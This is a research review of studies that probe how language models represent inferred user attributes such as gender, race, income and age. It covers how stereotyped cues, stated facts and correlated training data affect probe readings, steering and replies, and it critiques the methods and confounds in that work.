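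The scores differed between groups, though not always in line with stereotypes. Gemma-2-9B, for example, gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. The findings on race and gender are hard to interpret because the paper's main text describes differences between these groups, but a caption reports no significant ones. When the user also named a relevant profession, the gaps between groups typically shrank in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but often grew in Gemma-2-9B.

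The shrinking gaps look like partial screening off, with the job making the demographic cue less relevant. But the prompts put the profession last, next to the token where the researchers measured activations, so the demographic phrase may have mattered less only because it was further back. The direction also may not always track competence. In a separate hiring task, the candidates Llama-3-8B rejected often scored higher on this direction than those the model accepted. A phrase like "low income" could also be a direct cue for expertise, just as "woman" could be a direct cue for low pay.

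Yan and colleagues looked at how activations combine two sets of cues. They compared conversations containing hints of race, hints of gender and both, and recorded how far each moved the activations from those for a neutral conversation. Then they tried to reconstruct the combined shift from the separate ones:

v(both) ≈ α × v(race) + β × v(gender).

If the shifts simply added together, both weights would be 1. In Llama-3-8B they averaged 0.84 and 0.80. Across all five models and all pairs of attributes, the two separate shifts together had an average fit of 0.65 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for a single shift. Separate guesses would produce a roughly additive pattern, but this pattern doesn't rule out links between the guesses, because the shift for race may already include a shift in inferred income. The part that the two shifts failed to reconstruct could be specific to the combination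 of attributes or come from differences in wording. Yan and colleagues also caution that the shifts may reflect the topics of the hints rather than an inferred identity.

Probes for two attributes might miss a link between them because the link depends on other parts of the model. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) had Gemma-2-9B match names and professions with races and genders. They then switched off selected features, which are components that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the model's activations. Switching off some features reduced the model's stereotypes about professions without making it worse at matching names. So in that model, recognizing a group and associating it with a job depend on partly separate mechanisms. The experiment used lists of words rather than conversations with users, but it shows that a probe can identify a group accurately without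 revealing what the model associates with it.

Another approach compares the directions that the probes have learned. The cosine of the angle between two directions a and b is

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖).

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the directions for gender and income both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.5, moving the activations one unit along the gender direction moves the income reading by half a unit. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls such directions entangled and gives gender and professional position as an example.

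*Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) measured these angles for factual attributes, rather than attributes of users, through all 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B and compared them with the angles between random directions. In a space of about 8,000 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is nearly always within 0.04 of zero, so even 0.1 is unlikely to be chance. It may still mean little, because the study attributes the high cosines in the early layers to the processing of individual tokens rather than their meaning. The cosines then fell and rose again in the intermediate layers, which the study takes as a sign that correlated attributes share a representation.

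The probes' mistakes could be more informative than the angles. Suppose 1,000 men with high incomes talk to a model, and the gender probe classifies 100 of them as women. The income probe classifies 40 of those 100 (40%) as having low incomes, but only 90 of the other 900 (10%). All 1,000 users have the same true gender and income band, so the real-world correlation between gender and income cannot explain the difference. The model may have lowered its estimate of a user's income because it inferred that the user was a woman.

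The same words could also have misled both probes, for instance if some of the men wrote about part-time work and collecting children from school. The test therefore needs its own text baseline. A researcher would train n-gram classifiers for both attributes and check whether their errors coincide as often as the probes' do.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether the errors of a probe for one user attribute predict those of a probe for another. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) examines a related link, between gender and occupation, but for people named in a text rather than users. It uses a gender direction in the representations of their first names.

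### How correlated data can imitate a link

All these tests can detect a link between two attributes that exists only in the probes' training data. For example, a model might store the user's gender as one number (1 for a woman, −1 for a man) and income as another (1 for low, −1 for high), with neither affecting the other. The probes' training conversations might come from equal numbers of men and women, but with 80% of the women having low incomes and 80% of the men having high ones.

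The average activations are then (1, 0.6) for women and (−1, −0.6) for men. Subtracting the second from the first gives a gender direction of (2, 1.2). The same calculation for income gives (1.2, 2), and the cosine between the two directions is

(2 × 1.2 + 1.2 × 2) / (2² + 1.2²) = 4.8 / 5.44 ≈ 0.88.

The gender and income directions look almost like one attribute, although the model stores the two separately. The other tests also give misleading results. Along this gender direction, a woman with a low income has a reading of 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 and a woman with a high income has a reading of 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so changing only her income seems to change her inferred gender. An error in the income number would also disturb both the gender and income readings. If all four combinations of gender and income were equally common in the training data, the directions would be (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a cosine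 of 0.

Trained probes are also vulnerable to this, though less so than differences between averages. When the activations are noisy, giving some weight to the income number can make a gender probe more accurate. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that classifier probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict a concept without being necessary to it.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* compared four directions: from adversarial to benign intent, from scepticism about AI to trust, from low to high tolerance of its errors, and from a hostile to a conversational style. Their average cosine similarity was 0.91, and the paper concludes that the models organize these attributes along a single axis. If they do, they show something like the halo effect, rating users as generally good or bad. But correlated data may explain the result.

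But these directions are also differences between averages, and the training conversations came from two very different sources: about 27,000 ordinary chats and about 31,000 adversarial prompts, collected from attempts to get past models' safety training. If most users in the second collection seemed adversarial, hostile and sceptical, each direction would largely be the difference between the two collections. In the two-number model, attributes that coincide 82% of the time would produce a cosine of 0.91 even if the model did not link them. However, the labels here were the models' own answers about the user, so a correlation between them could be a sign that the models link the attributes. Recomputing the directions from the ordinary chats alone would help show whether the similarity comes from mixing the two sources.

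The role-played conversations from 2024 seem safer because each was meant to display a single attribute, but the researchers' check for other attributes does not rule out correlations that would distort a probe. In that check, GPT-4 reported signs of other attributes at rates of 1.3% or less. However, GPT-4 could not determine a user's education unless the conversation stated it, while the n-gram classifier got education right 97% of the time. A classifier trained on thousands of conversations can easily detect a pattern too faint for GPT-4 to notice in one.

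*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) tests ways to make probes more robust to spurious correlations, such as the one between hair colour and gender in a set of photographs. One is to train the probe on equal numbers of examples of each combination of hair colour and gender. Another is whitening, which transforms the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction.

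For user attributes, balancing the combinations in the data is safer than whitening the activations, because it removes the correlation from the data but leaves any link inside the model in place. If inferring that a user is a woman made the model more likely to infer that she is poor, the probe's income readings would still be lower for women in a sample where they earned as much as men. Whitening could hide that link because it removes correlations from the activations whether they come from the data or the model.

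Balancing works only for attributes that someone has labelled. Women and men with equal incomes may still differ in age or in what they talk about, and a probe can detect those differences instead of gender. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends counterfactual data, in which researchers intervene on the concept of interest and observe what changes. For a user model, that means sending two messages that differ only in one cue or stated fact.

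## How cues and stated facts change the inferred user

Neplenbroek and colleagues made this kind of comparison to study stereotypes. They built 14,000 conversations from templates, in which a user introduces themselves and then asks for advice six times about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. For example, a user might say that miso soup is their favourite food and ask what else to try. Most of the stereotyped items came from 141 social science articles. Three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, wrote the replies.

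The conversations cover 13 groups within four attributes: age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. They vary both what the user states and what the user talks about, and each combination answers a different question:

| | Neutral topics | Stereotyped topics |
|---|---|---|
| User states no group | What does the model infer by default? | Do the topics create an inference? |
| User states a group | Does the model keep the stated fact? | Do topics typical of another group override it? |

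The researchers trained their probes on the introductions alone. The probes reached 100% accuracy, which is unsurprising, since a text baseline would probably do as well on sentences like "I'm a woman". They are more informative at the end of conversations in which the user never named a group. This table gives the share of those conversations in which the probe chose the stereotyped group, with the share for neutral topics in brackets:

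| Topics typical of | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian users | 98.8% (7.4%) | 24.6% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Hispanic users | 89.0% (0%) | 53.8% (0%) | 5.4% (0%) |
| Women | 92.6% (35.6%) | 20.0% (0.1%) | 0% (0%) |
| Men | 71.9% (60.6%) | 10.9% (0.3%) | 10.5% (1.5%) |

In Gemma and Llama, mentioning a few foods and hobbies was enough to change the probe's reading of the user. But the models' own replies may have contributed. A reply about miso soup might well mention Asian food, and a probe trained on introductions such as "I'm an Asian person" could be responding to the word "Asian".

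A larger change in the probe's reading did not mean a larger change in the replies. After stereotypically Asian topics, Llama named Asians and no other racial group in 25.8% of its answers to questions where race was relevant, such as a request for authors from the user's background. Gemma did so in 0.2%, despite its much higher probe reading. The researchers counted keywords, so they missed some relevant answers from Gemma, such as those that mentioned Lunar New Year without naming a group. Even so, the 98.8% describes what a probe can read from Gemma's activations and is a poor guide to how strongly the inference affects what Gemma writes.

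### When hobbies contradict what the user said

The conversations in which the topics clash with a stated fact are a more direct test of the four accounts. These are some of the readings from Llama's probe after six requests:

| User says they are | Topics typical of | Stated group, neutral topics | Stated group, clashing topics | Topics' group, clashing topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman | Men | 91.2% | 55.0% | 38.6% |
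| A man | Women | 92.8% | 60.6% | 28.6% |
| Black | Hispanic users | 100% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Asian | Hispanic users | 99.2% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| White | Asian users | 64.7% | 43.1% | 54.2% |
| High-income | Low-income users | 98.0% | 77.0% | 0% |

Among women who discussed stereotypically male topics, the probe classified 38.6% as men, although each had stated her gender at the start. This should not happen if the language model represents each user as an individual, because liking beer is weak evidence of gender and becomes almost irrelevant once a user has said she is a woman.

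A model that simply adds up cues can get a user's gender wrong, even if it gives her own statement a lot of weight. Suppose her introduction makes the odds 999 to 1 that she is a woman, and she then mentions six hobbies that are each three times as common among men. If the model treats the hobbies as independent, they multiply the odds of a man by 3⁶ = 729. The odds of a woman fall to 999/729, or about 1.4 to 1, and a seventh such hobby would make a man more likely. But hobbies are often related, and someone who likes fishing is more likely to like hunting too. If the six together multiplied the odds of a man by only 9, the odds of a woman would still be 111 to 1. Treating related hobbies as independent evidence fits separate guesses or a crude group profile better than a model that combines everything it has learned about one woman.

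However, Llama retained the stated fact. When these women asked directly what their gender was, it answered correctly 97.6% of the time. The hobbies changed the reading at the point where the researchers applied the probe. That reading does seem to matter for the replies. When the researchers steered Llama toward "female" in the same conversations, the share of answers to indirect questions that referred only to women rose from 54.2% to 86.6%.

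The rows for Black and Asian users are evidence for an individual model. Stereotypically Hispanic topics produced a Hispanic reading in 53.8% of Llama's conversations when the user had stated no race, but in 1% or less once the user had said they were Black or Asian. The stated race therefore screened off almost all of the cue's effect. Age gave a similar result. Llama's probe classified 94.8% of users with childish interests as children when they had stated no age, but none when they had introduced themselves as older adults.

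Overwriting a stated fact is stronger evidence against an individual model of the user than retaining it is for one. A model with separate guesses would also retain a stated race if it gave explicit statements enough weight, even if it didn't connect race to anything else. But retention does rule out the simplest stereotyping account, in which the latest or most numerous cues always determine the guess.

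The other rows show that one number cannot summarize the effect. Even with neutral topics, the probe missed more than a third of the users who said they were white and classified about a quarter of them as Asian, so stereotypes explain only part of the 54.2%. With clashing topics, the probe recognized high-income users less often but never classified them as poor, so the missing 23% must have gone to its "no information" class.

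The models also failed in different ways. Gemma's probe classified 74.2% of Black users with stereotypically Hispanic interests as Hispanic, so the screening off in Llama does not extend to Gemma. OLMo's probe failed even on neutral topics, which did not clash with the user's gender. After six requests, it still identified 81.2% of the men but only 8.9% of the women.

Stereotypes can also override stated facts about people who aren't the user. In a Dutch example from *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), the text says that a grandson was struggling with an app, but the model still answers that it was the grandfather. Clashes between stereotypes and stated facts about the user may therefore come from a general weakness in applying facts to people, rather than from anything specific to the user model.

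Fuentes and Mueller found better evidence that models relate a stated fact to its context. They added either a relevant occupation or one from an unrelated field to the same work question, and the relevant one gave a higher expertise score for nearly every profession, so the models did not treat "I am a nurse" as a fixed amount of expertise. An individual model would produce this result because it would distinguish what a nurse knows about medicine from what she knows about programming. But matching vocabulary could also produce it, since a medical question and the word "nurse" belong to the same subject.

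### One occupation, two attributes

An occupation is evidence about both gender and income, so it can show whether a model's inferences about the two change together. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, first trained probes on 2,500 conversations in which users stated their gender, race and class. The conversations covered every combination of man or woman, Black or White, and rich or poor equally often, so these attributes were not correlated in the training data. The users also mentioned other people with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so the word "rich" alone did not reveal the user's class.

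The researchers trained a separate probe for each attribute in four open models. In the three larger models, given one random user from each of two groups, such as a man and a woman, a probe would correctly identify which was which more than 98% of the time.

They then applied the probes to messages that mentioned an occupation but no demographic facts. There were 50 occupations, with 25 messages for each. The table compares the readings with US statistics on the share of women in each occupation and its hourly wage. The figures are rank correlations, which are 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated:

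| Model | Gender reading and share of women | Class reading and wages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.785 | 0.430 |

One mention of a job therefore changed two readings, both broadly in line with the real workforce. This could happen in at least two ways. The model could make separate guesses, associating nursing with women and also with a certain wage. Or it could link the two attributes, inferring from "nurse" that the user is a woman and then lowering its estimate of her income because she is a woman. Nursing is a useful case because it is mostly female but fairly well paid in the US, so a class reading well below what the wage would suggest would point toward the second explanation.

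The same idea works across all 50 occupations. Suppose wages and the share of women have a correlation of −0.3. (This figure is invented.) If wages were the only thing connecting Magistral's class reading to the share of women, those two would have a correlation of about

0.43 × (−0.3) ≈ −0.13.

A correlation of −0.5 would mean that mostly female jobs received lower class readings than their wages could explain. The partial correlation, which removes the part due to wages, would be

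[−0.5 − 0.43 × (−0.3)] / √[(1 − 0.43²)(1 − 0.3²)] ≈ −0.43.

Even this would not prove that inferred gender lowered inferred class, since texts may describe mostly female jobs as lower in status for reasons other than pay. But it would test for a link much better than the two published correlations, each of which concerns only one attribute.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not report the angles between their gender, race and class directions, although their balanced conversations would make those angles easier to interpret than most. A further test would be to have users state only their gender and then check which class the model infers. In the training conversations, users stated all three attributes, so the model did not need to infer any of them.

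The class readings also depended on the kind of cue. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the models with a survey in which 398 Americans rated 59 items, including sports, vehicles and clothes, on scales of gender, race and class. For class, GPT-OSS ordered 88.9% of vehicle pairs as people did, but only 51.2% of clothing pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. If the model has a general estimate of the user's class, some cues that people find informative barely affect it.

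In the career-advice experiment, the researchers told a model which sport the user played, as though it had remembered this from an earlier conversation. The user then asked it to choose between a stereotypically male occupation and a stereotypically female one. GPT-5 chose the male occupation in 82.7% of cases when the sport was associated with men. According to the paper's text, it did so in 62.5% of cases when the sport was associated with women, a difference of about 20 percentage points. But a caption describes the measure as the share of stereotypical recommendations. On that reading, 62.5% would be how often GPT-5 chose the female occupation when the sport was associated with women, and the difference in how often it chose the male occupation would be about 45 points.

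The user's sport affected GPT-5's career advice, even though the model declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context instead. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that it inferred gender from the sport and acted on it. But the sport could have affected the advice directly, for instance if boxing suggests someone who would enjoy physical work. Neplenbroek and colleagues later found that topics can change advice in this way in real conversations. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could leave the sport in the text and steer the inferred gender.

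### A strong default or a failure to update

A 2026 post, *What gives you away*, includes a small version of that check. A user asked Llama-3.2-3B how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding one emoji changed the gender probe's reading from 0.88 male to 0.90 female, and the reply emphasized anxiety and reassurance more. Steering the activations back toward male while keeping the emoji removed that emphasis. This suggests that the emoji affected the reply by changing the inferred gender, although this is only one conversation and strong steering can have side effects.

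The main experiment used 520 minimal pairs, messages that differ in a single feature, such as an emoji, a typo or a more complex sentence. Different attributes responded to different features. Emojis moved the gender reading most, and complex grammar was the strongest stylistic cue for education. Socioeconomic status responded most to direct statements, slang and words about price, such as "cheapest" or "five-star". The pattern of effects was similar in three larger models, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92.

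Emojis also changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female, and the predicted socioeconomic status in 25% of pairs. If the model lowered its estimate of status because it had inferred that the user was a woman, the two predictions should tend to move together from message to message, and other cues for women should lower status too. Neither pattern is necessary if emojis are a direct cue for both gender and status.

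The most puzzling readings involved parents:

| Message | Probability of male | Odds of male | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 0.94 | 16 to 1 | 2.75 |
| "As a dad of three" | 0.996 | 250 to 1 | 5.5 |
| "As a mum of three" | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |

One reader doubted the last figure and suspected a fault in the method. The author replied that 0.50 means the phrase did not move the reading far enough from a strong male default, not that the model takes the mother for a man, and expected more conversation to correct it. The log-odds support this reply. "Dad" raises them by 2.75 and "mum" lowers them by the same amount, so the model updates equally in both directions. The result looks lopsided because the starting point is so far toward male.

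Besides starting from a strong default, the model may update too little. A change of 2.75 multiplies or divides the odds by about 16. If the reading had started at 0.50, "mum of three" would have lowered it only to 0.06, or about a one-in-sixteen chance that the user is a man. A person would treat the phrase as nearly conclusive, so the model's update is too small if the probe's figures roughly match the model's own probabilities. But a probe's scale also depends on how researchers trained it, so the symmetry is more trustworthy than the exact size of the change.

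Another reader asked whether the default came from the probe rather than the model. The author replied that the probe's training data contained equal numbers of men and women. When asked directly after one neutral message, the model answered "male" 78% of the time. In further tests the probe predicted "male" 85% of the time, and the author acknowledged that it might be somewhat biased. Other models may not have such a default user, but any that do will appear to ignore evidence against it.

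Neplenbroek and colleagues needed neutral conversations as a baseline. Gemma's probe classified the user as a child after every conversation on neutral topics, so its 99.8% rate after topics typical of children is not evidence that those topics triggered a stereotype.

### Whether different cues point to the same user

If a model has a single estimate of the user's race, cues that shift that estimate equally should change later advice in the same way. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested a looser version of this prediction with 14.8 million prompts. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a name, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, and used African American English as a further cue for Black users. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 answered questions about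 health, pay and the law.

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one given without any cue. Shifts from different kinds of cue for the same race had an average correlation of only 0.66, while shifts from the same kind of cue for different races had a correlation of 0.98. The shifts therefore depended more on how the prompt conveyed race than on which race it conveyed. Both correlations are probably too high, because all the shifts share the same no-cue answers and any random variation in those answers affects them all alike, but that would not easily explain the gap between the two figures.

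The models may have failed to infer race from the subtler cues. When Tonneau and colleagues asked about the user's race, Llama identified 99.4% of the users who had explicitly said they were Black, but only 14.5% of those who wrote in African American English and under 2% of those with an earlier conversation. If the models did fail, these cues would have had little effect on a shared estimate of race, and the shifts would have come mostly from other features of the text. OLMo never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger differences in its advice than in that of either other model. At least some of the apparent response to the user's race was probably a response to the wording.

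In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of cue in seven models and found that the results were highly correlated overall. This sounds more favourable to a single estimate, but they correlated the results themselves rather than the shifts from a no-cue answer, so task differences unrelated to the user could have raised the correlation. The cues also led to different conclusions about which groups the models treated differently, and explicit statements had stronger effects than subtle cues.

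Another analysis by Tonneau and colleagues provides the best evidence for a shared estimate. They predicted each model's answers from the race in the prompt, the race the model inferred and how difficult the text was to read. Inferred race was a significant predictor in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and in those seven it had a larger effect than the race in the prompt. One would expect this result if different cues affected the advice partly through one inference about the user. But the researchers asked for the inferred race in a separate question, so the model may have made that inference only when asked.

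## Whether different questions reveal the same user

Asking a model directly about the user's race produces a single answer, which the model may have inferred only because it was asked. Researchers can instead ask several questions whose answers depend on the user's race, without mentioning race, and check whether the replies all assume the same user.

Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit, built their measure of revealed belief on this idea. Transluce has also published the trained decoders. Their main dataset covers 80 attributes, from gender to how often someone exercises, with between 3 and 20 possible values each. Every item pairs a system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation, with a question from the user. The system prompt states or implies the attribute (for example, "The user is a mother of 2 children"), and a good answer to the question depends on that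 attribute.

The language model first writes two replies to each pair. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, then acts as a judge. It reads a reply and chooses the value that the reply assumed, from a list that includes "none of the above". It repeats this up to ten times with the list in a different order. The revealed belief is the average of the judge's probabilities over N replies and m orders:

p(a) = (1 / (N × m)) × Σ P(judge chooses a | reply, order).

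Suppose a user asks what to wear to a friend's wedding, and the model gives two replies. One recommends a dress, and the judge gives "female" an average of 0.9. The other recommends a suit, and the judge gives "female" 0.1. The revealed belief is 0.5, which is also what two ambiguous replies would produce. To study consistency, a researcher has to look at the individual replies before averaging their scores.

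### Why most of the prompts failed

Choi and colleagues kept a pair only if the intended value was the most probable one and its probability exceeded the model's default by more than 0.01. They measured the default by asking the same question with an empty system prompt. They kept 78,964 of 399,232 pairs (about 20%) for Llama 3.1 8B and 109,514 of 421,632 (about 26%) for the 70B version.

The 80% and 74% figures don't measure how often the models were inconsistent, because each pair contains a single question and the filter compares the reply only with the value the researchers intended, not with replies to other questions. A pair can fail because the question didn't need the attribute and the judge chose "none of the above". It can also fail when the model is right. For example, if the model already assumes with probability 0.95 that a user lives in the United States, and a system prompt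 confirming this raises the probability to 0.955, the pair is discarded because the rise is too small.

The comparison with the default is still necessary, because a model can give the same answer every time without inferring anything from the user. *DAIQ* (2025) audited models' guesses about the demographics of whoever wrote a neutral question. The models guessed at stable rates across runs and randomness settings, and the paper attributes the guesses to the models' priors.

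Some of the failures were probably errors by the judges. Choi and colleagues had two stronger models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, recheck the surviving pairs in two rounds, one for each kind of training question they were writing. Assuming four questions per pair, the published counts imply that about 61,200 of the 8B model's pairs passed each round, but 66,697 passed at least one. So roughly 11,000 pairs passed one round and failed the other.

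Whether a description survived also depended heavily on the form of the question. In a second dataset, users described themselves in ways that hinted at their gender, country, occupation or religion, then asked for a Wikipedia-style box of biographical facts about themselves. The researchers wrote the start of the box, up to "country =" for instance, so that the model had to fill in a value. About two thirds of these descriptions survived, slightly more with the 8B model than with the 70B.

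### Leading questions

Real conversations were much harder to work with. Choi and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of chats with people who had also filled in a survey about themselves. Many requests pushed the model toward a particular answer. For example, the request for a story almost always produced a woman. They found two requests that worked for gender in the 8B model, the biographical box and an obituary, but none for gender in the 70B model and none for any other attribute in either model. They then kept only the conversations in which the box and the obituary gave the same gender.

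A leading question can turn the same user into a woman in the story and a man in the obituary even if the model has one fixed estimate. Suppose the log-odds that a reply describes a woman are the sum of two numbers,

log-odds = s(user) + b(question),

where s is the model's estimate from the conversation and b is the push that the question gives. Take one user with s = 1 and another with s = −1, and let b be 0 for the biographical box and 5 for the story:

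| User | Box describes a woman | Story describes a woman |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 73% | 99.8% |
| s = −1 | 27% | 98.2% |

With ten stories for each user, nearly every character would be a woman and the two users would look alike. With a thousand, the first user would get two or three male characters and the second would get 18. The odds of a woman are about 7.4 times higher for the first user under both requests, because each request's bias multiplies both users' odds by the same amount. A researcher could therefore keep the biased requests, sample many more replies, and check whether this ratio stays the same. If it changed a great deal, or if stories and obituaries ranked the users differently, no single estimate could explain the replies.

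Choi and colleagues searched for requests with b close to 0, so their failure to find more of them is weak evidence about s. The story request did not distort the answers in the main dataset, where the system prompt gives much clearer evidence about the user. This supports the simple sum, in which a large s can outweigh b. Leading questions are enough to explain the trouble with PRISM, so the case for on-demand answers needs other evidence. Still, the result suggests that the wording of a request often influences the reply more than what these models infer from an ordinary chat.

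### What the decoder reads before anyone asks

If the model stores an estimate of the user, a decoder should be able to read it before the user asks the revealing question. Choi and colleagues trained their decoder to do this with a method called LatentQA. The decoder starts as a copy of the language model. The researchers insert the activations from a user's message into its input, in place of a row of question marks, and add a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" They train it to give the answer that the model's own reply presupposed. They leave out the activations from the system prompt so that the decoder cannot copy the attribute from there.

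In the training data, the user's message asks a question whose answer depends on the attribute, so the decoder could be learning to read an inference that the question prompted. The PRISM test avoids this because the decoder reads the last message of the real conversation, before anyone asks for a box or an obituary. The decoder matched users' true gender slightly more often than direct questioning did (61% against 56%), but its 73% agreement with the model's revealed belief is more interesting. A probe trained on users' true gender agreed with that belief less often. How impressive the 73% is depends on how often the model revealed each gender, since always guessing the more common one might do fairly well.

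Direct questioning did much worse on the larger model. When Choi and colleagues asked the 70B version about the user's gender, it was right 26% of the time in free-form answers and 6% in multiple choice, while the decoder scored 47%. Guessing between man and woman would be right about half the time, so ignorance alone cannot explain the 6%. The model must have mostly declined to guess or chosen an option that seldom applied.

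The decoder's success may be weaker evidence of a stable estimate in the activations than it seems. The decoder is a capable language model, and Barez and colleagues point out that such a system may reconstruct the original text from the activations and draw its own conclusion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this possibility on other tasks by giving the decoding model the text without the activations, and on some tasks the activations added nothing. The equivalent test here would be to train a copy of Llama on the text of the PRISM conversations and see whether it also predicts the revealed belief 73% of the time.

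The best evidence against this objection comes from an experiment that changed the model's neurons, the network's individual units, but not the text. Choi and colleagues found small sets of neurons that influenced which country the 8B model gave as its answer: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They altered these neurons while the model read a user's description of details such as a breakfast of kimchi stew. As the model's answer moved toward France, so did the decoder's, although the researchers had never trained the decoder on such edits. A decoder that accurately recovered the words and inferred the country from them would have kept answering South Korea.

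They also steered with the decoder itself, adjusting the model's activations in 20 small steps until the decoder predicted a chosen value. When the decoder read every layer, the model's replies changed to match in most cases. A decoder that read only one middle layer was about as accurate, but steering with it affected the replies much less, perhaps because the other layers still held enough information about the user to restore the original answer. Each of these tests used one kind of follow-up for a given attribute, so they support the existence of an internal state behind the answer to that follow-up, but don't yet show that several different answers share it.

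### Fetching the evidence when a question needs it

A December 2025 experiment in *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* looked more directly at when the model infers what the user believes. In their first message, simulated users implied that they believed, disbelieved or were unsure about a claim, such as that the Great Wall is visible from space. The conversation then moved to other topics for three to six turns before returning to the claim with a neutral question. At the end of that question, a probe on Qwen3-8B identified the user's belief 81.7% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a classifier that used only the wording.

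The author then stopped the final token from drawing on the first message and retrained the probe under the same restriction. Accuracy fell to between 38% and 40%, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. A probe for whether the claim was true still scored above 80%. So the model drew on the first message when the topic returned, rather than carrying the user's belief forward from token to token in a form the probe could read.

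This seems to support the on-demand account, but it is also compatible with storage. When a language model looks back at an earlier message, it retrieves the activations at those tokens, which may already contain a conclusion. A probe at the end of the first message identified the belief 93.1% of the time, compared with 86.4% from the wording alone. The model might have retrieved a stored conclusion that the user doubts the claim, or retrieved the words and inferred the doubt again, and blocking the route prevents both. The author also cautions that the experiment does not rule out a persistent state. Steering along the belief direction did not reliably change the replies.

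### When the stated age and the probe disagree

The 2025 forum post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* compared a probe's estimates of the user with the model's own reports. Its author trained age probes for Llama-3.2-3B on 600 role-played conversations, then wrote 96 more with Gemini 2.5 Pro's help in which the user changes partway through. In one, a child asks about a teddy bear, and the next message asks for a memo about project deadlines. The probe's estimate changed almost immediately when the new user announced the switch. Without an announcement, the change took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group.

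The model's own statements did not match. When the author asked whether the user was a child, an adolescent, an adult or an older adult, it overwhelmingly answered "child", whatever the user's age. It also did badly when the author assigned each age group a random six-letter code and asked for the code for the user's group.

In Elga and Rayo's terms, the model would need one row for the state that the probe reads and another for answering questions about age. But the method may have produced much of the gap. The question listed "child" first, and the author counted the first group mentioned in each reply, so a reply that began by repeating the options would count as "child". *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* guards against the effect of option order by rotating its multiple-choice options so that every value appears at every letter. The codes aren't a cleaner test, because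 a model this small may fail to follow the instruction even if it has the age right.

Steering the activations toward the user's true age group made both kinds of answer more accurate, which the author interprets as unlocking knowledge the model already had. However, the author used the correct answer to choose the steering direction, and steering toward "older adult" could make the model answer "older adult" for anyone. If steering toward the wrong age group changed the answers just as readily, the improvement would show only that the direction influences the stated age, not what information the model already had.

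### When different cues give opposite results

The reverse test keeps the questions fixed and varies the cue. Weeber and colleagues ran this test with 1,666 questions, including medical and legal queries, salary requests and posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. They signalled a gender, race or age group with a name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation. The name or statement went in either the system prompt or the user's message, and the earlier conversation was written by either a real person or a language model.

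The study tested whether replies differed significantly between groups for each of 24 combinations of eight tasks and three attributes. An explicit statement in the user's message produced differences in 20 combinations, real conversations in nine, and a name in the system prompt in only one. Another cue produced exactly the same set of differences as real conversations in only two of those nine, and it was a different cue each time.

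Even if a model holds one shared estimate of the user's group, different cues can produce different sets of significant differences, because a name may shift the estimate too little to reach significance where an explicit statement easily would. The differences should still point the same way, though, and the evidence fits that less well. Earlier conversations frequently led to lower scores for White users and higher ones for Black users, but on two of the tasks explicit statements did the reverse. Weeber and colleagues conclude that models do not seem to connect a conversation history, or even a name, to whatever represents an explicitly stated group. That may be right, but they used only five conversations per group and did not control the topics, so a few unusual ones could account for a reversal.

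Tonneau and colleagues found reversals on a larger scale. In eight of their nine combinations of model and task, at least one pair of cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about whether Black or White users received the more favourable reply. Comparisons of men and women also reversed in eight of the nine. Among different kinds of cue, names and explicit statements had the most similar effects on the replies, with a correlation of about 0.84, while dialect's correlation with the others averaged 0.49. But names and statements were both presented to the model as a bracketed memory note at the top of the prompt, so the shared format may explain part of the 0.84.

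### Many questions about one person

All these studies check one attribute at a time. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, came closest to questioning a model about many sides of the same user. They had seven models answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes, on behalf of each of 1,000 respondents. The models received either a list of demographic facts about the person or a short conversation about careers or investments that GPT-5 had helped generate from the same facts.

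To measure consistency, Zhong and colleagues compared a person's answers under the list with the same person's answers after the conversation, and divided the distance by the distance to two randomly chosen people's answers after theirs. A ratio of 1 means that the two sets of answers for one person are no more alike than those for strangers:

| Model | Career conversations | Investment conversations |
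|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.946 | 0.899 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.923 | 0.889 |
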